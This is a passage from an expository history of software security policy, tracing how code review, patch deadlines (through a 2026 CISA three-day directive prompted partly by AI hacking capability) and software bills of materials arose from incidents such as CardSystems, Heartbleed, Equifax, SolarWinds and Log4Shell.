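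Part of the gain came from turning features off by default. In *Development Impacts of Security Changes in Windows Server 2003*, Howard (2003) told outside programmers that his colleagues had spent a great deal of time reducing what a default installation exposed to attack. Microsoft issued one security bulletin for the new web server in its first two years, and it concerned a component that was not installed by default.

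The number of users also affects the count, because researchers and attackers have less reason to study a system that few people run. MCPmag's *Viewpoint* (2003) expected the new generation of servers to take several years to reach even half of those in use. Low use weakens the comparison less than it might, because Windows 2000 was also new during its own 320 days. Far more people were also looking for Windows flaws by 2003, which should have raised the later count.

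The process as a whole probably helped, though Lipner and Howard thought it premature to claim proof. The counts cannot show how much static analysis contributed, because training, threat modelling, compiler defences and code scanning all arrived together. Microsoft's security team ranked the parts of the SDL by opinion and put threat modelling first. The scanning tools found many overflows but missed others, so the team still required manual review.

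### CardSystems and Requirement 6.6

Payment card companies were the first outsiders to bring code review to many ordinary businesses. In June 2005 MasterCard announced that intruders at CardSystems Solutions, which processed payments for small shops, might have exposed 40 million card accounts. The intruders had used SQL injection, sending database commands to one of the company's web pages, where the program behind the page passed them to its database as if they were ordinary data. A static analyser can look for this fault much as it does in `read_name`, except that the untrusted value ends up in a database command instead of a memory copy.

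Visa and American Express announced that they would stop letting CardSystems handle their cards, and another company bought the business before the end of the year. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator, accused CardSystems of failing to guard against well-known attacks. In a 2006 settlement, the company agreed to outside security audits every two years for twenty years. CardSystems had passed a security audit under Visa's programme in 2004, and it had kept card data that the rules required it to delete.

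Version 1.1 of PCI DSS, released in September 2006, added Requirement 6.6. It called for firms with public-facing web applications either to have specialists review the code for common flaws or to place a web application firewall in front of the application, which inspects incoming requests and blocks those that resemble attacks. The clause was a recommended practice until 30 June 2008, when it became compulsory and card companies could enforce it through the same contracts as the antivirus rule.

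Requirement 6.6 let firms either review their web applications or buy a firewall, so it never made static analysis compulsory. The PCI council explained in 2008 that firms choosing review could use a human reader, a source-code analyser, or manual or automated testing of the running site. Version 4.0 of the standard later removed the choice for public web applications by requiring an automated defence in front of them from 31 March 2025. A separate clause still requires firms to review their own custom code before release, by hand or with a tool.

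The evidence that the CardSystems breach prompted Requirement 6.6 is circumstantial, though the timing fits. The requirement does not mention a breach, and the first version of PCI DSS, published six months before MasterCard's announcement, already included instructions to review custom code and guard against injection. The breach may have persuaded the card companies that a general instruction was too easy to ignore. But an audit was not a reliable way to check that firms had complied, since CardSystems had passed one while holding data it was forbidden to keep.

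### Aircraft and infusion pumps

Aviation regulators enforce the result but leave the method open, and they can refuse to certify an aircraft if they are not satisfied. Makers of airliner software follow the DO-178B standard, which sets its strictest objectives for programs whose failure could prevent a safe landing. Souyris, Wiels and colleagues describe how Airbus has used formal verification tools, including static analysers, since 2001 to help meet those objectives. They present the change as research that matured into an industrial method and do not link it to a crash. Airbus could accept the tools' demands partly because the alternative was a great deal of expensive testing.

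The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, took a more direct interest in code after years of harm. Between 2005 and 2009 it received about 56,000 reports of problems with infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into patients' veins, and it traced many of them to software. In 2010 it asked makers for more safety evidence and offered to have its own experts analyse their code before a formal application. The offer was optional, but the FDA could keep a pump off the market. Dignan quotes Chrisan Herrod, who had run security projects under FDA rules at a drug company, on how such power affects budgets: "The only reason I got any money to implement was regulation."

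### Heartbleed

OpenSSL is a free toolkit that many websites use to encrypt their traffic. Its "heartbeat" feature lets one computer check that another is still connected by sending a short message with its stated length and receiving the same message back. OpenSSL's code did not check that the stated length matched the message. A sender could transmit one byte, claim to have sent about 64,000, and receive nearby contents of the server's memory, which might include passwords or encryption keys. This flaw, Heartbleed, became public on 7 April 2014.

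Heartbleed was similar to the missing check in `read_name`, and the fix took a few lines. Wheeler (2014), in *How to Prevent the next Heartbleed*, notes that people routinely ran many tools on OpenSSL, including several designed to look for this kind of error, but none detected it. A team at Google found the flaw by reading the code, and engineers at the Finnish firm Codenomicon found it separately by fuzzing. The only analyser Wheeler could find that would have caught it in its normal configuration was CQual++, a research tool. His evidence is a report from an unnamed user at a government laboratory, who also found the tool rather difficult to run and interpret.

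Later tests gave the same result. For *Dealing with Code That Is Opaque to Static Analysis*, Miller, Kupsch and colleagues (2016) ran analysers on the faulty versions of OpenSSL and another widely used library, and the tools missed both flaws. An earlier study by Kupsch and Miller, cited in *Evaluating Bug Finders*, compared tools with a careful manual inspection. The tools caught simple programming mistakes but none of the flaws that required a deep understanding of the code.

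In `read_name` the untrusted data arrives two lines before the copy, but in OpenSSL it passed through several functions and data structures first, and the program often chose which function to call only at run time. GrammaTech's *Finding Heartbleed with CodeSonar* attributes its own analyser's failure to detect the bug to these long, indirect paths. Coverity could in principle have traced them, but Black Duck's *Detecting Heartbleed with Static Analysis* explains that doing so across a whole program tends to produce too many false alarms or take far too long. To avoid these problems, Coverity's engineers had accepted that it would miss some bugs, and these included Heartbleed.

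A rule requiring static analysis would not have prevented Heartbleed, because OpenSSL already had its code scanned and the scans did not find the bug. OpenSSL had only one full-time developer, and after Heartbleed a group of technology companies paid for more. Static analysis stayed optional for most software makers until several years later, when federal buyers began asking suppliers to attest to secure development practices.

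Tool makers responded within weeks. Coverity's engineers noticed that OpenSSL reversed the order of the bytes in the stated length before using it. Programs often do this to numbers from a network, because networks send the bytes of a number in the opposite order from the one many processors use. The engineers changed their tool to treat this reversal as a sign of untrusted data, so it no longer had to trace the value back to its source. To limit false alarms, the new rule warns only if the program joins the bytes into a larger number and then uses that number somewhere dangerous, such as the length of a copy. The rule found Heartbleed and a handful of other suspected faults in OpenSSL that the engineers hoped were false alarms.

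GrammaTech worked on a similar warning for its own tool. Greene (2014), who sponsored research on these tools at the US Department of Homeland Security, recommended in *Software Assurance* running several together because their results differ. Coverity's new rule resembled an antivirus signature in that its engineers wrote it after studying a specimen, but it had a wider reach because it could catch the same mistake in programs unrelated to OpenSSL.

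## Patch deadlines, 2003 to 2026

No tool finds every flaw before release, so customers' safety also depends on how soon they install patches. Patches are usually free, but someone has to notice that a machine needs one, and installing it takes staff time and can break other software. In some of the best-known attacks of the past quarter century, a patch had been available to the victims for weeks or months.

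| Attack | Patch released | Attack began | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer | 24 July 2002 | 25 January 2003 | 185 |
| Blaster | 16 July 2003 | 11 August 2003 | 26 |
| WannaCry | 14 March 2017 | 12 May 2017 | 59 |
| Equifax (data theft) | 7 March 2017 | 13 May 2017 | 67 |

### Slammer, Blaster and the monthly patch day

Slammer was a worm that attacked SQL Server, Microsoft's database program, through a buffer overflow. The worm was 376 bytes long and fitted into a single packet, and each infected machine sent copies to random addresses as fast as its connection allowed. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore and colleagues, 2003) puts the early doubling time at 8.5 seconds and estimates that the worm reached more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. It infected at least 75,000 machines, and its traffic disrupted Bank of America's cash machines and some airline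 flights. Slammer stayed in memory, so antivirus products that scanned files could not detect it.

Nobody can organise a patch in ten minutes, so only customers who had installed it in the previous six months were safe. Some of the others had reasonable excuses. The first version of the fix required administrators to copy files by hand, and some administrators did not know they were running SQL Server because other products included a small version of it. Microsoft also had unpatched machines, a year into its Trustworthy Computing initiative.

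The Blaster worm exploited a flaw in Windows and appeared only 26 days after the patch. Two months later, in October 2003, Microsoft began releasing most patches on the second Tuesday of each month. Customers had complained that they could not keep up with an irregular stream of fixes, and a fixed day let them plan testing and staff time. But a finished patch might wait weeks for release, and attackers knew which day to start studying the new ones. Microsoft could still issue urgent fixes early.

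The Blaster worm probably sped up Microsoft's move to monthly patch releases in 2003, though complaints about the irregular releases were older. The schedule bound only Microsoft, and customers could still leave a patch uninstalled for years.

### WannaCry and Equifax

WannaCry was ransomware that spread by itself between computers, encrypting files and demanding payment to unlock them. It used an attack tool taken from the US National Security Agency (NSA), which a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published in April 2017, a month after Microsoft released its patch. In England, WannaCry disrupted at least 81 of 236 National Health Service (NHS) trusts, the bodies that run hospitals, and led to an estimated 19,000 cancelled appointments. The National Audit Office found that the NHS's computing agency had told trusts in March and April to install the patch, but the health department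 had no formal way of checking whether they had.

Equifax, one of the three large US credit bureaus, had a much stricter rule. On 7 March 2017 the Apache Software Foundation released a fix for Struts, a free toolkit for building web applications. Two days later Equifax's security staff emailed more than 400 people, telling them to patch affected systems within the 48 hours that company policy allowed. The mailing list was out of date, and nobody patched the website where consumers disputed errors in their credit files. A scan the following week missed the flaw.

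GAO established in 2018 that intruders had already found the vulnerability and run commands on the site on 10 March 2017. They began taking data on 13 May and stole the records of about 147 million people before Equifax noticed at the end of July. Meeting the 48-hour deadline would probably have stopped the theft, unless the intruders had left another way in on 10 March.

In July 2019 Equifax agreed to pay at least $575 million, and up to $700 million, to settle with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer finance regulator and 50 US states and territories. The FTC's complaint described Equifax's order to patch within 48 hours and the company's failure to check that staff had done so. Equifax had set that deadline itself, so ignoring it gave regulators a simple way to show carelessness.

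### A month for card payments, a fortnight for British suppliers

The first PCI DSS, published in December 2004, required firms to install relevant security patches within one month of release. It did not mention any worm, but the deadline matched Microsoft's new monthly patch schedule. Assessors compared the patches installed on a sample of machines with the vendor's list, and a merchant that failed faced the same penalties as one without antivirus. Later versions kept the one-month limit for critical patches and allowed longer for the rest. Version 4.0 also applied the limit to high-severity patches in 2022, but version 4.0.1 reversed that change in 2024.

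A one-month patch deadline would have been too long to stop the Blaster worm. The UK government set a shorter deadline of 14 days for security patches in Cyber Essentials, a certificate it launched in June 2014 and soon required of suppliers bidding for contracts that involve certain sensitive or personal information. The current rules apply the deadline to flaws that the software's maker calls critical or high-risk, or that score at least 7 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard severity scale. Suppliers that miss it can lose the certificate, and with it the chance to bid for those contracts. IASME, the company that runs the scheme, made a missed deadline an automatic fail from April 2026.

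The 14-day measure was already three years old when WannaCry struck, but no one had required hospitals to meet it. In February 2018 an official from the NHS's computing agency told MPs that all 200 trusts inspected so far had failed the stricter, hands-on version of the certificate, some purely because of patching.

### The first three federal directives

US civilian agencies got their first common patch deadline in 2015. A 2014 law let the Department of Homeland Security issue binding operational directives (BODs), which are compulsory for most civilian agencies but not for the military or intelligence services. Since 2018 the department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has administered the directives.

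| Directive | Flaws covered | Time allowed | If an agency misses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOD 15-01, May 2015 | Critical flaws that the department's weekly scans find on internet-facing systems | 30 days | It must justify the delay in writing |
| BOD 19-02, April 2019 | Critical and high-severity flaws on the same kind of system | 15 days for critical, 30 for high | It must return a repair plan within three working days, and CISA may go to its leadership |
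| BOD 22-01, November 2021 | Flaws that attackers are known to have used, on any system | Two weeks by default, six months for flaws numbered before 2021 | It must take the system off its network |

CISA's *BOD 15-01* mentions Heartbleed only as an example of a flaw that attackers were probing for. The directive appeared two weeks before the government disclosed the theft of millions of federal personnel records, so public anger over that theft cannot explain it. *BOD 19-02* cites the shrinking time between the discovery of a flaw and its use by attackers. It also starts the clock on the day a scan first detects a flaw, whereas *BOD 15-01* started it with the weekly report.

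These directives carry no fines. An agency that falls behind must explain why, and the White House budget office learns of the delay. That was enough to change behaviour, at least where the department could see the results. GAO's *Information Technology* (2020) found that compliance with the 30-day rule reached 87 per cent in 2017 and then fell, which officials blamed on a government shutdown. Over four years, agencies fixed about 2,500 of 3,600 critical flaws in time. The department could verify those repairs with its own scans, but for some other directives it relied on what agencies reported.

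CISA's *BOD 22-01* made evidence of attacks the basis for choosing which flaws to fix first. Severity scores do not show whether anyone is attacking a flaw, and CISA calculated that attackers had used fewer than 4 per cent of all known flaws. The directive therefore created the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue. CISA adds a flaw if it has a public identification number (a CVE) and a clear remedy, and if there is reliable evidence that attackers have used it. The directive offers no waivers, though CISA will work with an agency that has severe difficulty complying. It names no incident, although CISA issued it less than a year after the government learned of a major espionage campaign against its own agencies.

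CISA's own figures showed the limits of a two-week deadline. Of the flaws that attackers exploited, 42 per cent were exploited on the day of disclosure, half within two days and three-quarters within 28 days. A deadline that starts when CISA lists a flaw can reduce the number of later victims but cannot prevent the first attack, because CISA lists flaws that attackers have already used.

### Log4j and the FTC's warning

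The catalogue was five weeks old when a severe flaw, soon called Log4Shell, became public in Log4j, a free component that many Java programs use to record events. Attackers were using it within hours. On 17 December 2021 CISA ordered agencies to patch or otherwise protect exposed systems by 23 December, although finding every program that contained Log4j was itself a substantial task.

CISA could not give that order to private companies. On 4 January 2022 the FTC warned them that it would use its "full legal authority" against firms that failed to take reasonable steps to protect consumers' data from Log4j "or similar known vulnerabilities in the future," and reminded them of what Equifax had paid. The warning set no deadline, and a company could learn what counted as reasonable only from a later case. But the FTC had used one company's settlement to threaten all the others, much as Judge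 Hand's ruling on one tugboat owner warned the rest.

### The three-day rule

On 10 June 2026 CISA replaced both BOD 19-02 and BOD 22-01 with a single directive, BOD 26-04. It keeps the KEV catalogue but abandons severity scores. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) asks four questions about each flaw on each system:

- **Exposure.** Can an untrusted outsider reach the system over a public network?
- **Exploitation.** Is the flaw in the KEV catalogue?
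- **Automation.** Can an attacker reliably automate every step, from finding a target to breaking in?
- **Impact.** Does the attacker gain total control of the system, or only partial control?

There are sixteen possible combinations of answers. *HOW TO USE THE CISA RESPONSE TIMELINE SSVC DECISION TREE*, a guide by CERT/CC (the Carnegie Mellon team founded after the Morris worm), lists the deadline for each. In the table below, "check" means the agency must also examine the system for signs that an intruder got in before the patch.

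| | Not automatable, partial control | Automatable, partial control | Not automatable, total control | Automatable, total control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In KEV, exposed | 14 days | 3 days | 3 days and check | 3 days and check |
| In KEV, not exposed | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days and check |
| Not in KEV, exposed | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
| Not in KEV, not exposed | Next upgrade | 60 days | Next upgrade | 60 days |

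Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, gave reporters a simpler version, according to AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies*. Three or more "yes" answers mean a three-day deadline. This matches the table if total control counts as a "yes". With fewer than three, the deadline depends on which answers are "yes". For example, a KEV listing alone means 14 days, while total control alone means the patch can wait for the next scheduled upgrade.

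A flaw in NetScaler, a device that many organisations put at the edge of their network to handle remote logins, shows how the table works. According to ComplianceHub (2026), the maker patched it on 30 June 2026 and CISA added it to the KEV catalogue on 26 August. The device is exposed because it faces the internet. The flaw is automatable, and an attacker does not need to log in first. It lets the attacker run code and take total control of the device. With the KEV listing, all four answers are yes, so the deadline was three days instead of the old default of two weeks.

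Even before CISA listed the flaw on 26 August, three of the answers for it were yes, which is enough for a three-day deadline without the check for intruders. According to Automox, which sells patching software, the clock starts when CISA lists a flaw or when the agency finds it on one of its own machines, whichever comes first. Once the new timelines bind, an agency that finds a flaw like this in early July will have three days from then to patch it, and will not be able to wait eight weeks for CISA to list it.

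Automox also writes that a flaw with four yes answers moves to a slower tier if the system is not exposed. But in CERT/CC's table, a listed, automatable flaw that gives total control keeps its three-day deadline even on an internal machine. Taking the NetScaler device off the internet would have extended the deadline, to 60 days, only before the flaw was listed.

The check for intruders addresses the problem Equifax had on 10 March 2017, because a patch does not remove someone who is already inside. Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, describes CISA's recommended timetable. Within 24 hours of a listing, staff should save any evidence that a restart would erase, and only then patch. They should finish a report within 72 hours.

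CISA's first stated reason for the directive is that attackers' use of AI "may further narrow" the time between a patch and an attack. The second is efficiency, because agencies had been treating too many flaws as equally urgent. The directive relaxes the rules for most flaws. At one large agency CISA studied, 1 per cent of flaws fell in the three-day tier and 60 per cent could wait for the next upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*.

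It depends on data, some of which does not exist yet. CISA says it publishes ratings of exploitation, automation and impact for every numbered flaw, but Garrity, in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA's Accelerated Remediation Timelines*, counts such ratings for only 45.8 per cent of them. His company sells the missing ratings, so he has an interest in reporting a gap, though his figure is specific enough to check. Agencies have to judge exposure themselves, and Automox says a system counts as exposed unless they can show that it is unreachable.

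### Whether Mythos caused the deadline

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic restricted a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its ability to hack, giving it only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, examines whether the public evidence supported alarm about the model. It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. Exploitation matters more for patch deadlines, because a model that can quickly turn a published fix into a working attack shortens the time customers have to install it.

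By early May officials were discussing a three-day default. Reuters, citing people familiar with the discussions, attributed them to fear of tools such as Mythos (*CISA Weighs Cutting Deadlines to Fix Digital Flaws Amid Worries Over AI*, 2026). When the directive came out five weeks later, Butera called it "an initial step to counter the increased capabilities of those emerging AI models" (Satter, *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise*, 2026). CISA also tied it to an executive order on AI that President Trump had signed the week before.

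The directive does not name Mythos, and three-day deadlines were not new. The security company runZero, whose research head, Tod Beardsley, used to run CISA's KEV catalogue, counted 31 entries in it that already had three-day deadlines when the directive appeared. ExecutiveGov's *AI-Driven Cyber Threats Push Federal Agencies Toward Faster Vulnerability Patching* notes several in the weeks before, and says talks about shorter deadlines "intensified" after the reports on Mythos. The decision-tree method of sorting flaws is also several years older than Mythos. Carpenter (2026), in *Understanding CISA BOD 26-04*, argues that the number of flaws had been rising, and the time to exploit them falling, for decades. BOD 19-02 gave nearly the same reason in 2019, without mentioning AI.

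It seems most likely that Mythos led CISA to turn an occasional deadline into a general one sooner than it otherwise would have. This did not require a disaster. Birkland's definition of a potential focusing event includes one that reveals possible harm, and the announcement of the model fits that fairly well. Acting was also unusually easy for CISA because it already had the legal power, a list of flaws and a worked-out sorting method, and the burden fell on other government agencies, which could complain but not sue. A rule for private companies would have been much harder to impose.

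Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to meet the new timelines in full, but CISA has already been setting three-day deadlines for individual flaws. On 8 September it listed a flaw in N-central, a tool for managing computers remotely, and gave agencies until 11 September to fix it, according to The Hacker News (2026).

### How quickly organisations patch

Most organisations take far longer than three days. Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, which CISA officials quoted when they announced the directive, found that organisations had completely fixed only 26 per cent of KEV flaws in 2025, down from 38 per cent the year before, and that the median time to a complete fix was 43 days. Verizon's sample is not a sample of federal agencies, and most private companies have no duty to follow the catalogue. Still, a median of 43 days would have been too slow for Blaster and barely fast enough for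 WannaCry.

The number of new flaws is probably part of the reason. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *CISA warns of persistent software flaws in exploits* that, according to CISA's review, additions to the catalogue in 2025 were about 20 per cent above the earlier trend. The review also found that operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water companies, were patching listed flaws faster than before but still missing CISA's recommended times.

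It is harder to establish whether the catalogue itself speeds up repairs. Bitsight, a company that rates organisations' security from outside, studied more than a million organisations in 2024 and found a median of 174 days to fix a listed flaw, against 621 for others. But listed flaws differ from the rest in other ways that affect speed, such as how much press they get. Bitsight also found that federal agencies, which must meet the catalogue's deadlines, were considerably more likely to do so than organisations that are not bound by them. This is a better comparison, and it suggests that the obligation has some effect.

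Patching speed also depends heavily on the type of machine. Tenable found that organisations took an average of 36 days to repair half of their flaws on Windows systems and 369 days on network appliances. Microsoft has released Windows patches monthly since 2003, and Windows can install them itself. To patch an appliance such as NetScaler, somebody often has to take it out of service, and everyone who logs in from home depends on it. The three-day tier falls most heavily on this kind of equipment.

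### The PHP flaws and the case against haste

In October 2026 the owners of a large share of the world's websites had a few days to patch. On 21 October the maintainers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70 per cent of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026) reports that researchers had found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models. Word leaked early, and many people feared attackers would use AI to write an attack before most sites had patched. According to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026), the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, were among those that temporarily limited access to their sites.

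The expected wave of attacks had not come by 26 October. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) describes successful attacks on a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but no mass exploitation. Site owners may have acted quickly, or the flaws may have been harder to use at scale than people feared, but five days is too short to tell. The episode shows that AI can find serious flaws in old, widely used code, and that defenders may have only days to react. It also suggests that a rule based only on known attacks would be too slow. BOD 26-04 sets a three-day deadline for fixing an automatable flaw that gives total control of a public web server, even if no attack has happened yet.

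Patching quickly carries its own risk, because a bad patch can do as much damage as an attacker. *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime* (Beattie and colleagues, 2002) weighs that risk against the risk of attack. Just after release, the chance that a patch is faulty is high and the chance of an attack is low. As days pass, other customers find the bad patches and vendors withdraw or correct them, while attacks become more likely. The paper places the best time to install where the two risks are equal, at either 10 or 30 days after release.

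If attackers now need hours where they once needed weeks, the risk of being attacked before patching rises much earlier, and the best time to patch comes sooner. The risk of installing a faulty patch remains. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It was an update to the company's detection rules rather than a patch, but it reached customers automatically and nearly all at once, and very short deadlines encourage that kind of release.

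Some organisations also cannot move that fast. Kecia Hoyt, of the security company Flashpoint, told Reuters that patching can require detailed tests and that three days is "simply impossible for some environments." Carpenter points out that the three days include weekends, and that large organisations often need a committee to approve changes. Beardsley doubted that more than a hundred agencies could keep up. Lawyers at Wiley Rein, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), called the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and worried that people would mistake them for a standard for every company. That worry is reasonable, because insurers and auditors had already adopted the older KEV deadlines. The lawyers also noted that the guidance does not address flaws for which no patch exists.

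Butera had already addressed some of this. He said agencies should be able to meet a three-day deadline, which was why CISA had not chosen 24 hours. He expected the time saved on low-risk flaws to free staff for the urgent ones. CISA's figures make this plausible if the 1 per cent share does not rise much, but Beardsley expected three-day deadlines to become frequent.

In November 2026, Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the NSA all had outages within a week. Associated Press's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) reports that the government and the companies found no evidence that the outages were linked or caused by an attack, and Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage. But organisations were racing to patch flaws that AI had found, and the US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to this patching. The NSA was hurrying without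 a deadline from CISA, because BOD 26-04 does not cover the national security systems it runs.

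## Software inventories after SolarWinds and Log4Shell, 2014 to 2026

An organisation can meet a patch deadline only for software it knows it has. A buyer usually sees only the name and version number of the finished product, and a software bill of materials (SBOM) is meant to show the components inside it. The US government took up the idea after the SolarWinds break-in, which an SBOM would not have revealed. Log4Shell, the flaw that SBOMs suited best, became public seven months after the government acted.

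### What an SBOM entry contains

The US Department of Commerce, in *The Minimum Elements For a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2021), gives seven fields for each component. Suppose a hospital books its patients with ClinicBook 4.2, an imaginary program from an imaginary company called Harbour Software. One entry in ClinicBook's SBOM might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Supplier name | Apache Software Foundation |
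| Component name | log4j-core |
| Version | 2.14.1 |
| Other unique identifiers | `pkg:maven/org.apache.logging.log4j/log4j-core@2.14.1` |
| Dependency relationship | Included in config-loader 5.0 |
| Author of SBOM data | Harbour Software |
| Timestamp | 4 October 2021, 09:30 UTC |

Each component has a unique identifier because people call the same component by different names. The author and timestamp show who compiled the SBOM and whether it might be out of date. Harbour would deliver the SBOM in one of three standard formats that other programs can read, and issue a new one with every release.

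### A copy of Log4j five levels down

In December 2021 the Apache Software Foundation released version 2.15.0 of Log4j to fix Log4Shell. ClinicBook contains an older version, but Harbour's programmers never chose it. They chose a component called report-builder, which brought the others with it:

```
ClinicBook 4.2
  report-builder 3.1
    pdf-export 1.8
      template-engine 2.4
        config-loader 5.0
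          log4j-core 2.14.1
```

Google (2021) surveyed Maven Central, the main public store of Java packages, and found that over 80 per cent of the affected packages had Log4j more than one level down in their dependencies. In most it was five levels down, and in some nine.

If the hospital has a complete SBOM for each of its programs, its staff can search them all for log4j-core versions below 2.15.0, which returns the entry above. They follow the dependency field upward, from config-loader to template-engine and so on, until they reach ClinicBook. That takes minutes, and they can then cut the server off from the internet and press Harbour for a fix. Researchers soon found more flaws in Log4j, and Apache released three further versions before the end of the month. Each time, the hospital only has to repeat the search with a new version number.

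Without SBOMs, the hospital's records show only "ClinicBook 4.2". Staff can search the server's disk for a file called log4j-core, but Java programmers often pack components inside other files, so a simple search may miss it. They can ask Harbour, which may have to ask report-builder's author. Or they can wait for ClinicBook to appear on the public list of affected products that CISA started on 13 December.

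The repair takes longer because Java components usually name the exact version of each component they need. Config-loader 5.0 will keep requiring log4j-core 2.14.1 until its author changes it, then the author of template-engine must adopt the new config-loader, and so on up the chain. Harbour can avoid this wait by listing a patched version of log4j-core as a direct requirement of ClinicBook, provided config-loader still works with it, because Java's build tools prefer the version named nearest the top of the chain. The hospital cannot do this. Google found that authors had fixed fewer than half of the Java packages affected by earlier critical flaws.

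The search also works only if the SBOM includes the components that other components depend on. Commerce requires only a list of the top-level components, with enough detail for the reader to look up the rest. A minimal SBOM for ClinicBook would therefore list report-builder but not its dependencies, and a search for Log4j would find nothing. To prevent a false sense of safety, Commerce also requires the author to mark "known unknowns", places where there may be more components than the SBOM lists.

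False alarms are also possible. A program may contain a flawed component but never run the flawed part, in which case the supplier can issue a machine-readable notice that the product is not affected. The public notice of a flaw may also list components that are not vulnerable. Google first counted 35,863 packages affected by the Log4j flaw, more than 8 per cent of Maven Central, because the notice listed both log4j-core and a companion called log4j-api. After Apache clarified that only log4j-core was vulnerable, the count fell to just over 17,000, or about 4 per cent.

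### The Royce bill and the Commerce Department's working groups

The idea of requiring software inventories from suppliers predates both SolarWinds and Log4Shell. On 4 December 2014, eight months after Heartbleed, Representative Ed Royce introduced a bill to require one from anyone selling software to the federal government. According to his announcement, *Reps. Royce, Jenkins to Shore Up Security of Government Used Software* (2014), suppliers would also have had to show that the components had no known vulnerabilities and make their products patchable. The bill was stricter than anything the government later adopted. Rosenzweig (2014) described it as a response to flaws like Heartbleed in open-source code.

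ProPublica's *H.R.5793* shows that the House referred the bill to a committee on the day Royce introduced it and took no further action. BillTrack50's *Cyber Supply Chain Management and Transparency Act of 2014* lists it as dead on 3 January 2015, when that Congress ended. A bill introduced in the last month of a Congress has almost no chance of passing, so its failure is weak evidence of what members thought of SBOMs. It does show that Heartbleed, which frightened many people, was not enough to get a requirement passed.

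In 2018 the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, invited software makers, their customers and security specialists to work out what an SBOM should contain. The participants wrote the documents themselves. Taking part was voluntary, and suppliers lost nothing by staying out. Hospitals and device makers tried exchanging SBOMs in 2019. By the end of 2020 the group had an agreed vocabulary, three workable formats and the support of a government office that wanted SBOMs to spread.

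### SolarWinds and Executive Order 14028

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that large organisations use to monitor their networks. Intruders got into the company's systems in 2019. Krebs on Security (2021) reports that an Orion update in October 2019 contained their test code, and that by February 2020 they were inserting a back door, later named Sunburst.

The attackers inserted the back door while SolarWinds was building Orion, that is, turning its source code into a finished program. According to SecurityWeek, a tool called Sunspot checked every second whether an Orion build was running and, when one was, replaced a single source file with a version containing the back door. *SUNSPOT*, a technical analysis by CrowdStrike, which helped SolarWinds investigate, describes a tool designed to do this without alerting the developers. SolarWinds then signed the finished program and sent it out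 as a normal update. Customers who installed updates promptly got the back door first, so in this case a short patch deadline would have made things worse.

About 18,000 customers installed an affected version of SolarWinds' software, though the intruders pursued only a few hundred of them. The security company FireEye, itself a victim, disclosed the attack on 13 December 2020. The victims included at least nine federal agencies, and the US government blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service.

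President Biden signed Executive Order 14028 on 12 May 2021, 150 days after the disclosure. Its section on the software that agencies buy directed NIST, the federal standards institute, to write guidance covering ten practices for suppliers, and directed the White House budget office to make agencies follow it. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Improving the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2021), begins the list with securing the systems on which suppliers build software, which includes separating them from other systems, requiring strong authentication and monitoring for intruders. Automated checks for vulnerabilities are fourth on the list, and providing an SBOM for each product is seventh.

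SolarWinds was clearly the main cause of the order. The order set up a Cyber Safety Review Board, modelled on air-accident investigators, and required it to begin with the events of December 2020. The ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline happened five days before the signing and added to the urgency, but the press had already reported on a draft in March.

### Why the order asked for a component list

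An SBOM for Orion would not have exposed the back door. The intruders changed a file that SolarWinds had written, in a legitimate component that the SBOM would have listed with its correct name and version. An SBOM can also include a hash of each component, a short string calculated from the file's contents that changes if anyone alters the file. Commerce recommended hashes in 2021 but left them out of the minimum. A hash would probably not have exposed the back door either, because SolarWinds would have calculated it from the finished file, which already contained the back door, and every customer's copy would have matched. To notice the change, someone would have had to rebuild Orion on a clean machine and compare the results.

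The build controls at the top of the order's list address the SolarWinds attack much more directly than the SBOM does. The drafters criticized commercial software for lacking transparency, resistance to attack and "adequate controls to prevent tampering by malicious actors", and only the last of these describes SolarWinds. They included the SBOM because they were writing about the whole software supply chain, which covers both suppliers whose own builds are corrupted and suppliers who unknowingly ship someone else's bug. An SBOM helps with that kind of bug.

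The software bill of materials (SBOM) was also ready. The order gave Commerce 60 days to publish an SBOM's minimum elements, which would have been far too little time for a new idea. NTIA (2021) asked for public comments on 2 June and stopped accepting them on 17 June. Allan Friedman (2021) announced the result in *NTIA Releases Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials* on 12 July, the Monday after the deadline. This is close to a textbook case of Kingdon's policy window, since the SBOM's advocates had drafted it for a different problem. Its form may also have helped, because a buyer can ask for a document, whereas checking a supplier's build systems takes inspectors, and the government had very few.

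In its paper, Commerce cautions that SBOMs are no panacea and that the elements "should not be interpreted to create new federal requirements".

### Log4Shell

Log4Shell was the kind of incident SBOM advocates had been describing for years. A Log4j feature, proposed by a volunteer in 2013, treated certain text in a log entry as an instruction to fetch something from another computer. An attacker who got such text into a log, for instance by typing it into a login box, could make the server fetch and run a hostile program. An engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported the flaw privately on 24 November 2021, and it became public on 9 December.

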